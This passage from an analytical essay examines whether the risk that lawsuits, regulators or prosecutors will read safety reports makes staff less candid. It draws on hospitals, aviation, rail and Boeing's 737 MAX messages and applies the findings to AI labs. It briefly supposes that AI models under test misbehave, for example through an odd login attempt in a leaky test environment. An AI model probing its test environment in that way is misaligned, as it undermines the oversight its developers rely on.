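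British trainee doctors must keep a portfolio of written reflections on their work, including their mistakes. After word spread that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's reflections to convict her, many doctors said they would stop writing honestly about errors. The Medical Protection Society, which supported her defence, replied that her portfolio had not been part of the evidence before the jury. The doctors were wrong about the trial, but a court could still order a doctor to hand over such notes because no legal privilege protected them.

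Doctors' statements during an angry dispute are weak evidence of what they later wrote. Trainees could not easily stop writing reflections, because they needed them to progress. They more likely wrote blander ones, which a count of portfolio entries would not show.

A government-commissioned review led by Norman Williams recommended in June 2018 that the GMC lose its power to demand reflective notes, but it did not propose protecting the notes from the courts. Joint guidance from the GMC and other medical bodies then advised doctors to anonymise their reflections, focus on what they had learned, and put the factual details elsewhere. This advice is sensible, but like General Motors' advice to its engineers, it teaches people to write with an outside reader in mind. Doctors must still put the facts of a patient's care in the medical record, whereas a lab researcher who leaves a worrying detail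 out of a message may not be required to record it anywhere else.

### The case against blaming lawsuits

Hyman and Silver, two law professors, had once accepted that malpractice suits lead clinicians to hide errors. When they looked for evidence, they found no study showing that doctors report fewer errors where the risk of a lawsuit is higher. They then examined places where that risk was low. If lawsuits lead clinicians to hide errors, clinicians there should be more open about them.

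In 1987, American doctors were at least five times as likely to be sued as British ones, yet British officials also described widespread under-reporting of errors. At two hospitals that required staff to report errors, between a third and a half of affected patients never learned of the error. British doctors had also created a culture of blame much like the American one, and lawsuits alone could hardly explain it.

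American veterans' hospitals are a closer comparison because they share a country and a medical training system with other American hospitals. Their patients can sue the government over negligent care, but not the individual doctor or nurse. Even so, congressional auditors found in 1987 that these hospitals were seriously under-reporting safety incidents, and Hyman and Silver describe a culture in which staff humiliated colleagues who made mistakes. After managers began to emphasise reporting, with no change in staff's exposure to lawsuits, reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 22 in 1988 to about 4,000 in 1992.

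Staff seem reluctant to report near misses, even though a patient who has not been harmed has nothing to sue over. In a 2000 survey by a medication safety institute, only 30 per cent of respondents thought it very likely that colleagues would report an error that reached a patient without causing harm. For a hazard that had not yet led to an error, the figure was 8 per cent.

Michael Leonard, an anaesthetist and chief of surgery in Denver, once gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of the one that reverses paralysis. The two drugs had similar packaging and sat in the same drawer. The patient was unharmed. When Leonard told his five partners, he learned that four of them had made the same mistake and never mentioned it, although they could have done so at almost no legal risk. A pharmacist then relabelled the paralysing drug and moved it to another drawer. The researcher's post about a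 leaky test environment likewise reports a problem before anything has gone badly wrong.

Hyman and Silver go further and argue that lawsuits can make care safer. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists faced expensive claims, and their professional society responded by studying old malpractice files to learn how patients had been hurt. It then introduced monitoring standards and redesigned equipment. By the usual account, deaths fell within about a decade from one in every 10,000 to 20,000 operations to one in 200,000. A dissenting study put the later rate at one in 13,000, which would mean little improvement, though anaesthetists may by then have been accepting much frailer patients. Legal discovery and the paperwork it produced gave doctors information about dangers that they had not collected themselves.

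These comparisons suggest that removing the threat of lawsuits would not by itself make clinicians candid, but they don't show that the threat has no effect. Britain and the United States differ in many ways besides their lawsuits. British doctors can lose their licence over an error, and veterans' hospitals could discipline their staff. A near-miss report also carries legal risk for the hospital, because if the same hazard later injures someone, the report proves that managers knew about it. Casper's argument for written warnings depends on this kind of evidence.

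Legal protection may also do little to increase error reporting while shame keeps clinicians quiet. An experiment that removed only the legal risk could then find no change in reporting, even if that risk would become the main obstacle once hospitals stopped blaming people. Hyman and Silver themselves allow that liability might make clinicians both more careful and less open. Whether patients benefit would then depend on which effect is larger.

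The most direct comparison in this literature is a 2003 survey of the fifty states, known here only through Schwartz's citation. It found about the same level of under-reporting in systems that kept reports confidential as in those that did not. This is evidence against a large effect of confidentiality. But states may have adopted confidentiality where hospitals were most reluctant to report, and a simple comparison between states would then hide some of its benefit.

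### Hospitals that learned from being sued

Schwartz, a law professor, interviewed 35 people who manage legal risk and patient safety in hospitals about how lawsuits affect their work. She also sent a survey on the subject to the more than 5,000 members of a national organisation of risk managers, and 413 replied. Fewer than 5 per cent of respondents said they rarely or never used information from lawsuits to improve safety.

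A patient's complaint sometimes alerted a hospital to an incident that no member of staff had reported. Sworn testimony revealed details that an internal inquiry had missed, and patterns across many claims pointed to problems in a department or procedure. Hospitals also used closed cases as teaching material. The legal process thus uncovered some errors that internal reporting had missed, even though people blame it for making staff hide errors.

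Interviewees also said their hospitals had become more open. One recalled that, five years earlier, hers had been "a very hush-hush environment" where nobody discussed litigation. By the time of the interview, staff were much more willing to talk about what had gone wrong, even with a lawsuit pending. Of the 293 respondents who answered a question about apologies, 81 per cent said their hospital had a policy of apologising to patients when care fell short.

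Legal protection for apologies seemed to make little difference to whether hospitals had these policies. In states that kept an apology from being used against a doctor in court, 84 per cent of hospitals had one, compared with 80 per cent elsewhere, and chance could easily explain the gap. However, having a policy does not show that doctors actually apologise. One risk manager in a state without protection thought its absence made doctors less comfortable about speaking fully to patients.

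Two features of the study limit its support for the sceptics. About 8 per cent of the people who received the survey replied, and they may have come from hospitals proud of their record. More importantly, the respondents were risk managers, who could describe what their hospitals encouraged but not what frightened junior doctors chose to leave out. Several said that some doctors still feared getting into trouble.

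Participants attributed the growing openness partly to legal confidentiality for internal discussions of error, along with disclosure rules and managers' growing interest in safety. Malpractice suits and candid discussion coexisted in these hospitals partly because lawyers could not read all of the discussion. Schwartz provides good evidence that an organisation can discuss errors openly despite liability, but much weaker evidence that it could do so without any confidentiality.

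The University of Michigan's hospital is the best-known example in this debate of openness about errors. In the early 2000s, it began to investigate errors, tell patients what it had found, apologise, and offer compensation when its care had been at fault. Its leaders reasoned that legal discovery would reveal the truth anyway, so they might as well share it before both sides paid for years of litigation. Many lawyers expected this honesty to attract lawsuits. Schwartz reports the following before-and-after results from studies of the programme.

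| Measure | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Average liability cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 | −44% |
| Claims filed in the year (1999 and 2006) | 136 | 61 | −55% |

Full disclosure did not produce a surge in claims, but it is harder to say how much of the fall the programme caused. The figures follow one health system with no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been declining across Michigan for other reasons. The hospital improved its claims handling and safety work at the same time, so the figures can't separate the effect of candour from that of better management. The veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, had adopted a similar policy in 1987. Hyman and Silver report that it received more claims, because patients learned of errors they would otherwise have missed,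 but settled them so cheaply that it still saved money.

Neither result measures whether staff reported more errors to their own managers, which would be closer to the question about lab messages. The programmes are still indirectly relevant. In the simple model of the choice to write, Michigan let outsiders learn nearly everything but seems to have reduced the resulting loss. A lab might achieve something similar by answering investigators promptly, though it cannot always settle with a prosecutor as a hospital can with a patient.

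### How much harm goes unreported

Incident reports alone cannot show how many incidents staff fail to report, so HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started from patients' medical records. It used a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders checked the records for signs of harm, and doctors then reviewed the suspicious cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had hurt a patient. These included both errors and unpreventable complications. The Inspector General then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had recorded the events.

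HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives the main findings of a follow-up on patients discharged ten years later. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the supporting figures.

| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found by reviewers | 302 | 299 |
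| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Recorded by the hospital | 14% | 35% |
| Not recorded | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

In the first study, hospitals had recorded only two of the eighteen events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. In four of the unrecorded cases, patients bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs. Every hospital that answered had a reporting system, and all states had some form of peer-review privilege. But the 2005 Act was barely in operation, because the government did not publish its detailed rules until November 2008. The first study therefore shows how much went unreported under the older state protections, but provides little evidence about the federal one.

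Hospitals did better in the second study, which TechTarget described as an improvement in reporting. The Act had been in place for a decade by then, but so had electronic records and many other safety programmes. The second study also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports, which may explain some of the improvement. These figures don't isolate the effect of legal protection.

For the 2012 report, hospital administrators told HHS OIG that staff probably had not regarded most of the unreported events as reportable. These events made up 62 per cent of all the harm that reviewers found. Staff had seen no obvious error, thought the harm was a normal side effect, or met the problem so often that it no longer seemed worth reporting. Another 25 per cent were events that staff would usually report but had not this time. Administrators suspected that people were busy or assumed a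 colleague had filed the report. They did not name fear of lawsuits as a reason. In the follow-up, staff had again not considered the event to be harm in 46 per cent of the missed cases.

If the administrators were right, perfect legal protection could have led staff to report at most the 25 per cent, and probably much less. Training seems to have mattered more. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, because hospitals had taught them to watch for falls, but they reported only one of seventeen catheter-related injuries. Fear of lawsuits doesn't easily explain the difference, since falls can lead to lawsuits too.

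But administrators were guessing at other people's motives two years after the events, and they were answering a federal inspector. They would be more comfortable saying that staff did not realise an event was reportable than saying that staff were afraid of them. HHS OIG also acknowledged that some hospitals might have withheld incident reports from the study because they worried about confidentiality and liability. Fear of outside readers could therefore have made reporting inside hospitals look worse than it was.

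Reports to outside authorities were rarer still. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had recorded in the follow-up, and that they reported five of those. An earlier review, described in *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, had concluded that hospitals mostly failed to report events to states because they had not spotted them. That cannot explain the ten unreported events here, which the hospitals knew about. Some hospitals may have misread the rules, and 15 cases are too few to settle much, but reluctance to tell a regulator is a more plausible explanation for this result than for staff's failure to report events inside hospitals.

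In the simple model, a researcher has already decided that something is a warning and only has to choose whether to write it down. Most of the hospital staff in these studies apparently never saw the events as warnings. Lab researchers who watch AI models misbehave in tests every day could easily come to regard an odd login attempt as routine, much as nurses did with catheter infections. Limiting what overseers may read would not change that, but a clear list of events that staff must report might.

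### England's protected investigations

England's legal protection covers information gathered by an investigator rather than reports submitted on a form. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which gained its legal powers in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022, examines serious risks to patients to find their causes. It does not decide who was to blame or whether anyone owes compensation. It can require people to answer questions and hand over documents, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Aviation investigators work in a similar way.

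In exchange, the law restricts disclosure of nearly everything the investigator holds for an investigation, including interview records and staff messages, unless it is already lawfully public. An employee who discloses this material without authority commits an offence. Courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators generally cannot use the investigator's reports as evidence unless the High Court allows it.

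The investigator may still disclose material when its own inquiry requires it, or when someone is suspected of obstructing that inquiry. It may also warn a person who can deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, but only to the extent necessary. Anyone else who wants the material has to apply to the High Court. The judge must weigh the interests of justice against the chance that disclosure would deter people from giving information and so make care less safe. The government originally wanted coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, to have easier access, but the House of Lords removed that exception, so coroners have to apply to the court too.

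This protection doesn't hide the original evidence. Police, coroners and the family's lawyers can still seek the patient's records and the hospital's emails in the usual ways, and they can question the nurse who spoke to the investigator. The law protects what she told the investigator, so others have to find out what happened without it. Bereaved families may find that hard to accept if the clearest account of a death is in a file they can't see.

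The arrangement also depends on staff believing that the investigator is separate from the people who can punish them. In July 2025, the government announced plans to move the investigator's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Even if the move left the legal limits on protected material unchanged, staff might say less to an interviewer who worked for the same organisation as the prosecutor.

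## Aviation and rail: reporting protected from punishment

In US aviation, the agency that receives safety reports has no power over the people who write them. This arrangement grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic instruction and barely missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but other airlines never heard about the near miss, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

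The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would report more if someone else received the reports, because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. That August, NASA agreed to receive the reports instead, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still pays for most of the system, but NASA funds the director's post to keep it independent (NASA, 2016).

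### How a report to NASA works

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude. Another aircraft passes closer than it should, but nobody is hurt. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens if she reports it:

1. She sends NASA a written account. Her name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They pass crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with her name attached.
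3. For any other report, they can use the strip to contact her with questions. They stamp it with the date and return it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. They delete anything that could identify her or anyone she mentioned. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA once they have done this.
5. NASA publishes what it learns from the reports for airlines, the FAA and the public.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and a federal regulation forbids it to use them in enforcement, unless they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA may still learn about the altitude error from radar or from the other crew. It can then find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. Her mistake must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found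 her in violation in the previous five years. And she must prove, usually with the stamped strip, that she sent her report within ten days of the violation or of when she should have noticed it.

A pilot who has just made a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it, because the receipt can protect them from punishment if the FAA finds out. This makes the number of reports a poor measure of candour. A pilot who expects to be found out gains more from reporting than one who is sure nobody noticed, although the second pilot may know about a hazard that nobody else does.

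The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over. That record probably reassures pilots more than the wording of the rules does. But the system protects only the report. If the pilot also texts her captain about the mistake, investigators can obtain the text in the usual ways. A similar channel for AI labs would leave the researcher's post about the leaky test environment as exposed as before.

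### When the regulator reads the reports too

Once NASA's staff have removed the names from a report, nobody can retrain the pilot or ask her airline why its procedures confused her. Many US airlines therefore also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes as a way to get employees to report possible precursors of accidents.

In a typical programme, a committee of one member each from the company, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report and decides by consensus. If the committee accepts a report, the employee may have to take extra training but normally faces no punishment from the FAA or the company. It rejects reports that involve crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety.

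An FAA inspector therefore helps discuss reports that staff wrote about their own mistakes. Employees accept this because there are limits on how the inspector may use the information. They can find it harder to trust their employer. In 2008, the programme for pilots at American Airlines lapsed after the company and the union failed to agree on protections against company discipline. Staff may therefore care less about a regulator's access than about what their own managers do with the same report.

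Airlines also monitor flight data from recorders on each aircraft, which log speed, height and many other measurements. Software flags events such as an approach that was too fast. A gatekeeper, usually a pilot acting for the union, is typically the only person who can link the data to a crew, and calls them to ask what happened. Since 2001, an FAA regulation has barred the agency from using data from approved programmes to punish pilots or airlines, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Like the transcripts of an AI model's actions, flight data show what happened even if nobody reports it, but the gatekeeper still needs a frank answer from the crew to learn why.

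Rules outside the United States leave more to judges and prosecutors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for accident investigations. *Drawing the Line*, Hudson's report for the Dutch parliament, quotes the one on confidentiality, which bars countries from releasing witness statements, cockpit recordings or investigators' opinions for purposes other than accident investigation. A judicial authority can allow release if it decides that disclosure matters more than the harm to future investigations, and a pilot cannot know in advance what it will decide.

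An EU directive of 2003 told member states not to prosecute people for inadvertent breaches that came to light only through mandatory reports, except in cases of gross negligence. A 2014 regulation extended protection to people mentioned in someone else's report and restricted punishment by employers. The exception for gross negligence may be narrow in practice. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), published by GAIN, an international network of airlines and regulators, the psychologist James Reason estimated that aviation organisations judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. Even so, a controller who makes a mistake can't be sure whether it will be judged culpable.

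### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Denmark changed its rules twice within a few years. In 1997, its aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of safety reports under the country's freedom of information law. *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007), says that airlines complained and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

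This is one of the few figures for what happened when outsiders suddenly gained access to safety reports. It suggests a much larger effect than British officials described after their own freedom of information law. But Christensen presented it ten years later, on a slide with no counts, to an audience he was trying to persuade of the value of confidentiality. The slide also doesn't distinguish between pilots who stopped writing reports and airlines that stopped forwarding them. Airlines that kept the reports could still have learned from them.

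Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001, and since that August pilots, controllers and certain others have had to report hazardous events. A person who reports within 72 hours is immune from punishment for the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Officials may not disclose reports, and anyone who breaks this confidentiality can be punished. At Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, supervisors put each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024). The investigators reveal a name to managers only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about someone's competence.

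Reports from controllers then rose from 15 a year to 980, according to GAIN. The figure comes from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair. It is roughly in line with official data. The Danish regulator counted 3,617 reports of all kinds for 2002 in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), and about 24 per cent of them, nearly 870, concerned air traffic.

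The 65-fold increase partly reflects a wider range of reported events, so it doesn't prove that fear had silenced almost everyone. Hudson, who also drew on Nørbjerg, explains that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The new law added equipment failures, departures from procedure and other events. Reports of lost separation roughly tripled, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. GAIN places this rise in the first year after the law, while Hudson places it two years after.

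| What people reported | Change | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reports to the regulator, 1996 to 1998 | Fell by half after forced disclosure | No counts; airlines may have withheld them |
| All controllers' reports | 15 to 980 a year | The law covered many new kinds of event |
| Controllers' reports of lost separation | About 15 to 40–50 a year | Reporting became compulsory too |
| Pilots' reports of flight incidents | Up more than 75 per cent | Reporting became compulsory too |

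The threefold rise is the fairest measure for controllers, but it cannot isolate the effect of immunity, because Parliament made failing to report an offence at the same time as it protected those who reported. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller was protected only if she had reported it too, which gave controllers another reason to report. Naviair may also have encouraged reporting by briefing its staff thoroughly, setting up a new investigation department and telling people what it had learned from their reports.

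The rise in pilots' reports may have been mostly a recovery. If their reports halved by 1998, as the total did, and stayed at that level until 2001, a 75 per cent increase would have returned them to only about 88 per cent of their 1996 level. In that case, confidentiality mainly undid the damage from disclosure, even with the help of a legal duty to report.

Reports in the first two years alerted the regulator to aircraft straying onto runways. It traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and campaigned to warn pilots. Christensen shows such incidents in private aviation rising from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then falling to 9 in 2006. A real improvement seems more likely than a growing reluctance to report, because the total number of reports had averaged about 3,700 a year.

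### The Dutch controllers

On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a trainee controller cleared a Delta Air Lines jet for take-off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 in time to stop. An assistant controller, who had no ground-radar screen, had misjudged the truck's position after an unclear radio exchange. The buttons for the runway's warning lights were ambiguous, and the trainee's coach was also supervising the rest of the tower. Dutch air traffic control (LVNL) investigated and made 23 recommendations, all about equipment, staffing and procedures.

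Two years later, a prosecutor charged all three controllers with endangering aircraft. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), a judge acquitted the assistant in August 2001 and fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each. On appeal in 2002, a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. SKYbrary adds that controllers filed 50 per cent fewer incident reports over the years of the case, but gives no source for the figure.

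The earliest source for the figure seems to be a Flight International news item by Moxon, who attributes it to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Eurocontrol and the European Commission had just held a workshop that called for laws to protect controllers from prosecution. Eric Kroese, then head of LVNL, told Moxon that his organisation was "still suffering because of it". The figure must have come from LVNL's own records, so later repetitions of it add no independent support.

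Houtman's (2009) master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, charts reports from 1999 to 2008 and shows a dip in 2001. Houtman, a former aviation police officer who had moved to LVNL, links the dip to the sentencing. But the first sentences came only in August 2001, so the formal charges, brought around the end of 2000, would more easily explain a low total for that year. LVNL (2024) instead says that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. Reporting at LVNL probably fell, but the size and timing of the fall remain uncertain.

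Houtman also asked two Dutch airlines whether reports had fallen after their accidents led to judicial investigations, one of which ended in the prosecution of pilots. Both said they had seen no fall. One supplied its figures, which dipped in 2003 and later rose after a campaign to encourage reporting. The airline could not connect the dip to the investigation, but allowed that the investigation might have had an effect too small to see. Houtman suggests that alarm may spread faster among controllers because they talk with many colleagues during a shift, whereas a pilot spends it with one.

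Ignorance may also limit the effect, since people can't hold back because of a legal risk they don't know about. Houtman asked a 28-year-old pilot what she would tell the police after an imaginary collision. She said she would answer honestly that she had not seen the other aircraft, and was appalled to learn that they might arrest her for manslaughter. A well-publicised trial makes many people aware of the risk at once.

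LVNL calls its experience one of the only reported cases in which a prosecution reduced reporting to an air traffic organisation. Such falls may be rare, or few organisations may look for them. Either way, organisations with an interest in ending prosecutions had more reason to publicise a fall in reports than an unchanged number.

The Dutch response kept a role for prosecutors. A bureau within the aviation authority receives the reports and passes one to prosecutors only if it suspects intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors may not use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, but they may use it to guide an investigation or as evidence against someone else. They need a judge's permission to obtain data from a company's internal safety investigation. LVNL also tells the prosecutor directly about serious events, and the bureau, the prosecutor and the industry meet four times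 a year to discuss what counts as negligence. LVNL says the arrangement has built trust and that no prosecutions in commercial aviation have followed for more than ten years.

Private pilots have fared less well. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Decision* (2023) concerns a pilot who took off from a taxiway close to another aircraft in 2021 and, a year later, made a hard landing after an abnormal approach. The airport reported both events. The bureau did not think the first report alone justified a referral, but it referred both after the second. It also found that the pilot had not filed the reports required of him. The system did not punish honest reporting or a single mistake in this case, so people who report their own errors can take some comfort from it.

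### New Zealand's cockpit recordings

A cockpit voice recorder captures what pilots say to each other as they work, including doubts, jokes and half-finished thoughts, so it resembles a lab's chat channel more than any incident form does. In New Zealand, pilots could switch the recorder off, and the law did not yet require airlines to fit recorders or pilots to use them.

In June 1995, an Ansett New Zealand aircraft hit a hillside near Palmerston North while its crew dealt with faulty landing gear. Four people died. The police wanted the cockpit voice recording as evidence against the pilots, but the Transport Accident Investigation Commission refused to release it. In 1997, the Court of Appeal held that the international protection for recordings was not part of New Zealand law, and the police took the recording under a search warrant (Scoop's *International Pilot Union Welcome NZ Cockpit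 Move*). FlightGlobal reported that they charged the captain with manslaughter, based partly on the recording. SKYbrary's *DH8A, Ansett, Palmerston North NZ, 1995* says he was later acquitted.

Flight International reported at the time that some foreign pilots had said they would turn off their recorders in New Zealand airspace in response. Later accounts sometimes say that pilots did disable them, but the reporting from the time shows only the threat. New Zealand pilots had made a similar threat in 1985, when they said they would disconnect all flight recorders if an American court obtained a tape for a passenger's injury claim (*Pilots object to tapes being released*). The investigation commission (TAIC) also found that the Ansett pilots' contract contained a condition meant to keep the airline from installing voice recorders at all. Pilots clearly disliked being recorded, but they were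 defending a bargaining position as well as expressing fear.

In 1999, Parliament barred the use of cockpit recordings against flight crew in criminal or civil cases and opened the way to making recorders compulsory. The transport minister, Maurice Williamson, pointed out that the police could still interview pilots and use other evidence against them (Scoop's *Boost For Aviation Safety*). Owen Jennings objected that immunity ignored grieving relatives, and he preferred to let the High Court decide case by case, under a strict test (Scoop's *ACT Opposes Government On Cockpit Voice Recorders*).

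The government's original bill proposed court-ordered disclosure, but a parliamentary committee rejected this for cockpit recordings after receiving many submissions against it. The same committee left air traffic control recordings unprotected so that the regulator could keep using them to enforce airspace rules (Clerk of the House's *Select Committee Business* (1999)). Controllers could not switch off their tapes, which may have weakened their case for protection. AI lab staff are more like pilots, since they can phone a colleague instead of writing.

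New Zealand's regulator also tried to reassure people who report incidents, by promising to take legal action only over reckless behaviour. GAIN reports that the regulator itself doubted this would convince anyone while the statute still made carelessness alone an offence, and thought many people hesitated to report for that reason. People who write reports know that one official's promise may not bind the next.

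### Two crashes and two court rulings

Laws that restrain regulators don't necessarily stop private lawyers from seeking safety reports. In December 1995, an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Families who sued the airline asked for the reports its pilots had filed under its safety action programme. In 1997, a federal judge in Florida refused the request, accepting that disclosure might discourage pilots from taking part. The judge recognised a qualified privilege for the reports, meaning that plaintiffs could obtain them only by showing a strong enough need.

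A federal court in Kentucky took the opposite view eleven years later, in 2008. The case arose from an August 2006 crash in Lexington, where a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for it, and 49 people died. Comair argued that its pilots' reports were privileged. The court found that Congress had restricted what the FAA could release from such reports but had not created a privilege against discovery from the airline itself, and it declined to create one.

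Neither court had data on how pilots would respond, so both had to guess. Trial courts elsewhere don't have to follow either ruling, so an airline cannot assure its pilots that their reports will stay out of a lawsuit. US airlines still kept running these programmes after 2008. Plaintiffs normally sue the airline, while a pilot worries about her licence and her job, which the programmes still protect. Clinicians face similar uncertainty about the courts under patient safety laws. Comparing the number of reports at several airlines before and after the Lexington ruling would show whether this uncertainty affects reporting much.

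### Close calls on the railways

American railways traditionally disciplined workers who broke operating rules, so a worker who ran a train through a misaligned switch had good reason to keep quiet if nothing derailed. In 2007, the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, began trying a version of aviation's reporting system at sites run by Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak.

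A worker who reported a close call was protected from discipline by the railway and enforcement by the regulator, with exclusions much like those in aviation. An outside agency, first a federal statistics bureau and more recently NASA, removed the worker's name. A team from the union, the railway and the regulator then looked for causes and proposed fixes.

The regulator commissioned an evaluation that followed the sites for several years and looked at accidents as well as reports. This was a better test of safety than the Danish figures, since the number of reports can rise without anyone becoming safer. Midway through, the evaluators found that one site was moving about 31 per cent more rail cars between incidents such as derailments than it had before. They also described better relations between workers and managers.

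The improvement is encouraging, but it is hard to tell what caused it. The 31 per cent compares one site with its own past, and a single site has few enough derailments for chance to matter. The railways had volunteered, and managers willing to give up discipline may have been improving safety in other ways. Workers also received three things at once: confidentiality, immunity and a team that acted on their reports. Hudson cites a 1990 study at a petrochemical company where staff reported near misses involving equipment more readily than those involving organisation, apparently because they thought managers could fix equipment. The rail workers may likewise have reported more because someone was fixing the problems they reported.

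After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, large freight railways promised to join the programme, but most then held back because they wanted to keep the right to discipline workers in some cases. Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, started with a trial for about 1,000 employees in 2024.

### What Boeing's staff wrote to one another

Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. In January 2020, Boeing released more than a hundred pages of internal messages that it had given to the FAA and Congress. One employee wrote that the aircraft was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Another asked a colleague in 2018 whether he would put his family on a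 MAX flown by pilots trained on its simulator, and said he himself would not.

Boeing had formal channels through which such doubts could have reached the regulator. The FAA delegated some of its certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey of those employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, according to the House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes. Some of the people who wrote the released messages dealt with the FAA regularly, yet told one another things they did not tell the agency.

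Earlier disclosures were closer to the cause of the crashes. In a 2015 email that the committee made public in October 2019, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Like the researcher's post about the login attempt, it was a brief technical question from someone who wasn't sure. Boeing executives told the committee that engineers had considered the question and judged the design acceptable under the safety rules. If an FAA specialist had seen the email in 2015, they could have asked to see that judgement three years before the first crash.

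This is the strongest case for letting a regulator read ordinary messages. The protected channels described above depend on someone deciding to report, and they mostly serve people who operate equipment, not those who design it. In November 2018, an airline captain told ASRS that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". But airline pilots learned how MCAS worked only after the first crash, while people at Boeing had known for years.

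Still, most of the January 2020 messages concerned simulators and Boeing's efforts to avoid extra pilot training, and much of their language expressed contempt rather than specific warnings. The 2015 question stands out in hindsight, but before the crashes it was one email among a vast number, and an inspector would have needed to understand MCAS to see why it mattered.

Boeing apologised for the messages and said it would discipline some employees. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, had told a colleague in a 2016 chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about MCAS. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2021, and his lawyers argued that the chat described a faulty simulator. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Prosecutors had charged no other individual over the MAX by then. If Forkner and his colleagues had expected the FAA to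 read their chats, they might have told the agency sooner or had the same conversations by phone.

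## What AI labs have shown so far, and how the effect could be measured

Lawyers and journalists have obtained internal messages from AI companies too, but nobody has published a comparison of how staff wrote before and after this happened. The direct evidence is a few episodes in which messages became public or a company acted against researchers over what they shared or wrote. The table lists five of these episodes and how strong each is as evidence about fear of regulators.

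| Episode | Who obtained the material | Documented change in behaviour | Value as evidence about regulators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Musk's lawyers, through discovery | None since the disclosure | Very low |
| OpenAI's deleted book data | Authors' lawyers, by court order | A lawyer suggested a blander channel name | Low |
| Leaked post at Anthropic | Journalists, from an unknown source | The author apologised for his tone | Very low |
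| OpenAI's dismissals | Outside evaluators, allegedly | Former staff say colleagues are afraid | Low, because the fear is of the employer |
| Meta's research rules | Journalists, Congress and the SEC, from a former employee | New rules for researchers within weeks, according to staff | Moderate |

### Messages that came out in court and in the press

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in 2026. Musk's lawyers obtained the founders' emails and texts, as well as notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to himself in 2017. Most of this is about money and control of the company. No published account shows that OpenAI's staff have written differently since the messages and notes became public.

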